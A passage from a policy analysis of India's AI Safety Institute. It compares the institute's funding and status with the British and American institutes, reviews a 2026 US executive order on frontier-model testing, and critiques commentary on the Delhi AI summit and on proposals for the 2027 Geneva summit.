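In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the task force that became its AI Safety Institute, roughly fifty times the Indian pillar's five-year allocation. The two sums cover different things, though. The British money launched an organisation with its own technical staff, and the task force originally had to promote the use of AI as well as study its risks. The Indian money mainly supports work at institutions that already have staff and buildings, and researchers can get subsidised computing power through another pillar.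 The gap is still very large after allowing generously for these differences, and the Indian institute's mandate is almost as broad.

### The institute in late 2026

Official descriptions of the institute have been inconsistent. IndiaAI wrote in its May 2025 call for partners that the institute "has been established", and the guidelines committee wrote that November that the Mission "has instituted" it. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Shrivastava's remark almost a year later. The most likely explanation is that the institute has a name, a mandate and some associated projects, but is not yet a formal organisation.

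Its staff and partners are equally hard to identify. Neither the January 2025 announcement nor the call for partners names a director or gives a staff count, and the contact address for applicants was at the ministry. The officials who speak publicly about the institute run the wider Mission. It is unclear which organisations IndiaAI chose after the call closed in July 2025, or how many cells are operating. The institute does not appear to have published a test of any AI model.

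Before the February 2026 summit, Ray found the institute "notably absent" from the agenda, even though "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of the summit's seven themes. She argued that safety should be part of every theme, and gave the example of an AI system that advises small farmers. A system trained for good average accuracy may fail in unusual weather, and a confident but wrong forecast can be disastrous for a small farmer. An institute that knew Indian farming could test for such failures, which a foreign laboratory might overlook.

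The government does not seem to have answered her criticism directly. In the second half of March, a month after the summit, its magazine New India Samachar (2026) said the hub-and-spoke model connected companies, universities and government bodies, with work under way on ten themes. It mentioned eight responsible AI projects, although Ray had counted thirteen projects months earlier. The magazine may have counted only the first call or reused an old description.

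In February, Haksar complained more broadly that the government had set up the new framework for AI governance without transparency, and that the public had heard little about how the AI Governance Group would answer to parliament. National Herald has long had ties to the opposition Congress party, so its hostility to a government project is no surprise. But a similar complaint could be made about the institute, since the public still can't easily find out who runs it.

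## How the British and American institutes changed, and India's international role

While India was planning its institute, the British and American institutes changed their names and what they worked on. Bharadwaj's April 2026 essay for the collection by Singh and colleagues describes these changes but does not discuss India's own institute. The changes matter for the Indian institute because other countries are more likely to use Indian test results if their own institutes test for similar things.

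### The turn to security

Bharadwaj dates the shift to the Paris summit of February 2025, where Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security. The American vice president argued that the talks should move on to AI's opportunities, and that Europe's heavy regulation could slow innovation. Days later, the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

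The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, a change the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It stayed inside NIST, the standards agency. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

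Bharadwaj says the early institutes generally worked on managing AI risks and agreeing on common safety measurements. The current ones seek voluntary commitments from companies, help write international standards and test models for national security risks. He says they have broadened their scope beyond earlier concerns about bias and freedom of speech.

"Broadened" seems the wrong word, at least for the United States, since Lutnick did not name bias among the risks. The security risks were not new either. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the British government published, had already recorded that the countries at the first summit were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. So the American institute apparently kept some of its old subjects and dropped others.

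The American institute may have changed little. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents the new centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission under another name. The testing did continue. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American government test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute.

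In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving its AI Office centralised oversight of AI systems, partly to reduce bureaucracy. Bharadwaj includes this in the same shift as the British and American changes, but expanding a regulator's authority has little in common with turning an advisory body towards national security.

Bharadwaj doesn't say what the shift means for India. Many of the Indian safety projects concern bias and fairness, while the British and American institutes now give priority to weapons and cyberattacks. India could still exchange methods with them, but they may have little use for its results on caste bias.

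### The American order of June 2026

About a month after Bharadwaj's essay appeared, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires treasury and security officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

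Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. NIST has only a consultative role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

Companies' cooperation with the government then looked much less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which temporarily removed them from public use. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration reportedly approved a wider launch in July.

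The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, took up the same argument in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which therefore doesn't count as independent support. The think tank is also a committed opponent of the administration, though Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His argument is still persuasive, because a company that has just seen a rival lose access to its market has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request.

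Outsiders struggle to judge the system and cannot catch its mistakes because the government has kept the details secret. It finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it.

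Bharadwaj was right about the turn to national security. His emphasis on voluntary commitments and his focus on the renamed institutes have held up less well. CAISI may still do much of the technical testing, but the order gives the most important decision to an intelligence agency.

### The word "safety" in the summit declarations

Bharadwaj also traces the change in the four summit declarations, where he counts 15 references to "AI safety" at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in Delhi. He concludes that governments shifted their focus from existential threats towards making AI secure, trustworthy and useful.

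His figures are close to the number of times "safe" or "safety" appears, as the table shows, but they don't match the number of times the phrase "AI safety" appears. The counts leave out titles.

| Summit | Bharadwaj's count | "AI safety" | "Safe" or "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 7 | 12 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

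The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), also on the British government's website, reaches 14 only if one counts the title and the word "safeguards". The difference matters a little for his argument, because the exact phrase was most common in the Seoul declaration, which is also much shorter than the Bletchley one. The decline therefore began after the second summit rather than the first.

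Bharadwaj also miscounts the signatories slightly. He gives nine countries and the EU for Seoul, but there were ten countries, and his text leaves out South Korea, the co-host. For Paris, he gives 57 countries in the text and 58 in the table. The table is right, according to the list the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published.

The number of countries that joined the New Delhi declaration is harder to establish because it kept rising. Bharadwaj gives 92 countries, plus the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. The Indian embassy in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries and the same two organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91 by 24 February, including organisations. More countries may have joined by April, but Nidhi Singh, in the same Carnegie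 India collection as Bharadwaj, gives just over 92 countries and organisations combined. Bharadwaj probably counted the organisations twice.

None of these errors changes the overall pattern. The more serious problem is that a word count shows only which words governments were willing to sign. Some of the mentions at Paris only refer to the earlier summits, and how often a government uses the word "safety" doesn't show whether it tests models.

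The rest of the Delhi text is better evidence for Bharadwaj's view that the subject changed. It doesn't contain the words "risk" or "frontier", whereas the Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called for safety testing. The Delhi signatories recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and suitable policy frameworks. Bharadwaj's claim that India broadened the earlier focus on safety is harder to accept, because security usually concerns deliberate attacks and misuse, while safety also covers accidents and systems that escape human control.

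Bharadwaj treats the American and British signatures as a sign of India's success in balancing different approaches to AI. Getting them was a diplomatic achievement, especially since China and Russia also signed. But the declaration contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes, so it was easier to sign.

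### Ravindran's defence of the Delhi summit

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, rejects the charge that India abandoned safety. He chaired the summit's Safe and Trusted AI working group, so he was defending his own work when he spoke to Nidhi Singh for a Carnegie India podcast in June 2026. In the episode, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran 2026), he estimates that more than 60 percent of the summit's events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That category is too broad for the figure to show much about safety. Carnegie India's written summary of the episode replaces "access" with "trust", which makes the claim sound stronger.

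His better argument is that countries that don't need AI to provide basic services can easily discuss existential risk, but developing countries could use AI to improve health care, schools and government. Opening the summit with talk of a remote catastrophe would have been the wrong way to address them. He also thinks trust is a wider goal than safety, because it requires that people can see a system is safe.

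This is a good reason to include other risks alongside catastrophic ones, but a weaker reason to leave frontier risks out of the declaration altogether. Later in the interview, Ravindran admits that AI models' new ability to find and exploit software flaws had taken people by surprise, and that India has to rely on foreign models to defend itself. A hospital that uses AI to treat poor patients also needs protection from such attacks.

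He can point to some practical results. Twenty-two countries endorsed his group's guidance note on the issues a national AI policy should address. At the summit, thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, also voluntarily committed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The second commitment matters for safety in India, although Ravindran says the organisers kept both commitments "lightweight" and two companies still declined to sign.

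### The AI Safety Commons

The working group's other main result is the shared repository that Bharadwaj calls the AI Safety Commons. He takes it as evidence that India remained committed to safety even though the declaration avoided the word. However, the repository's official name, the Trusted AI Commons, also omits "safety".

The repository is meant to collect benchmarks, testing methods and advice for places with little money or data. A health ministry that wanted to check a medical chatbot in a local language could look there for an existing test instead of designing one. As of June 2026 the organisers had begun to gather material but had not opened the repository. Ravindran expected India to host it and said governments had not promised enough money for it to develop new tests. He hoped it would first show researchers where the gaps were.

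The separate Global AI Impact Commons covers successful uses of AI, such as Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in Africa. A government could look there for a tool worth adopting, then use the Trusted AI Commons to learn how to test it.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute would be well suited to host the Trusted AI Commons, since its mandate includes benchmarks and Indian testing tools. This is an inference, as neither Bharadwaj nor Ravindran proposes it.

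### Bharadwaj's proposals for Switzerland

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Bharadwaj suggests that Switzerland first try to get countries to agree on what "secure" and "trustworthy" AI mean. They could then write norms for developers to follow and find out whether the world can build the capacity to comply with them. He thinks Switzerland suits this task because it is neutral and already hosts many international organisations.

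Bharadwaj also wants the Swiss to start discussions on an institution like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost of equipment that few of them could afford alone. The new body would offer independent audits of AI models, including tests for local conditions. He says evaluation is expensive, so it is often limited to large technology companies and state-backed institutes. The new body would give developing countries and startups access to evaluation tools and a part in the safety process.

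The two ideas depend on each other, because auditors need a standard to judge a model against. The audit body would especially help India, whose safety budget is tiny. Indian researchers could write tests for caste bias or Indian languages, and the shared body could run them and supply the computing power.

The comparison with CERN doesn't hold for access, because physicists don't need a company's permission to study a particle, but the auditors would need permission to examine a closed model before its release. After release, they could test openly downloadable models freely and closed ones through the public service. Bharadwaj doesn't explain who would pay, whether companies would have to cooperate or what would happen when a model failed.

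He is more pessimistic about a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He argues that the countries leading in AI have little interest in one, and at the Delhi summit the United States strongly opposed any mechanism for governing AI globally. An audit service would require less from governments than an inspectorate, but it would still need American companies to cooperate, and the June order suggests that their government would want a say in that.

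### India and the international network

India's formal place among the safety institutes is uncertain. At the AI Seoul Summit, it did not join the leaders' declaration, only the broader ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). India was not on the 2025 list of members of the network of safety institutes, and it is unclear whether it has joined since.

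Research institutes and civil society groups launched the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI at the Delhi summit, with the IndiaAI Mission's approval. Ravindran, who is involved in it, describes it as unofficial. The network could help Indian researchers develop tests with countries that have similar problems, but its members have no obvious way to get early access to American models.

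Even membership of the official network might not solve that problem now. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Indian analyst Bharath Reddy also discussed how the order affects access to frontier models and countries' control over their own AI. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), he notes that the American government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks.

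Ravindran thinks governments now have to negotiate access, since companies probably don't control it alone. He would prefer India to catch up with the two countries that have the most capable models, but suggests using its large market as leverage in the meantime. A working institute would strengthen India's position in these talks, because the Americans would want to know who would test the model and how they would keep it secure.
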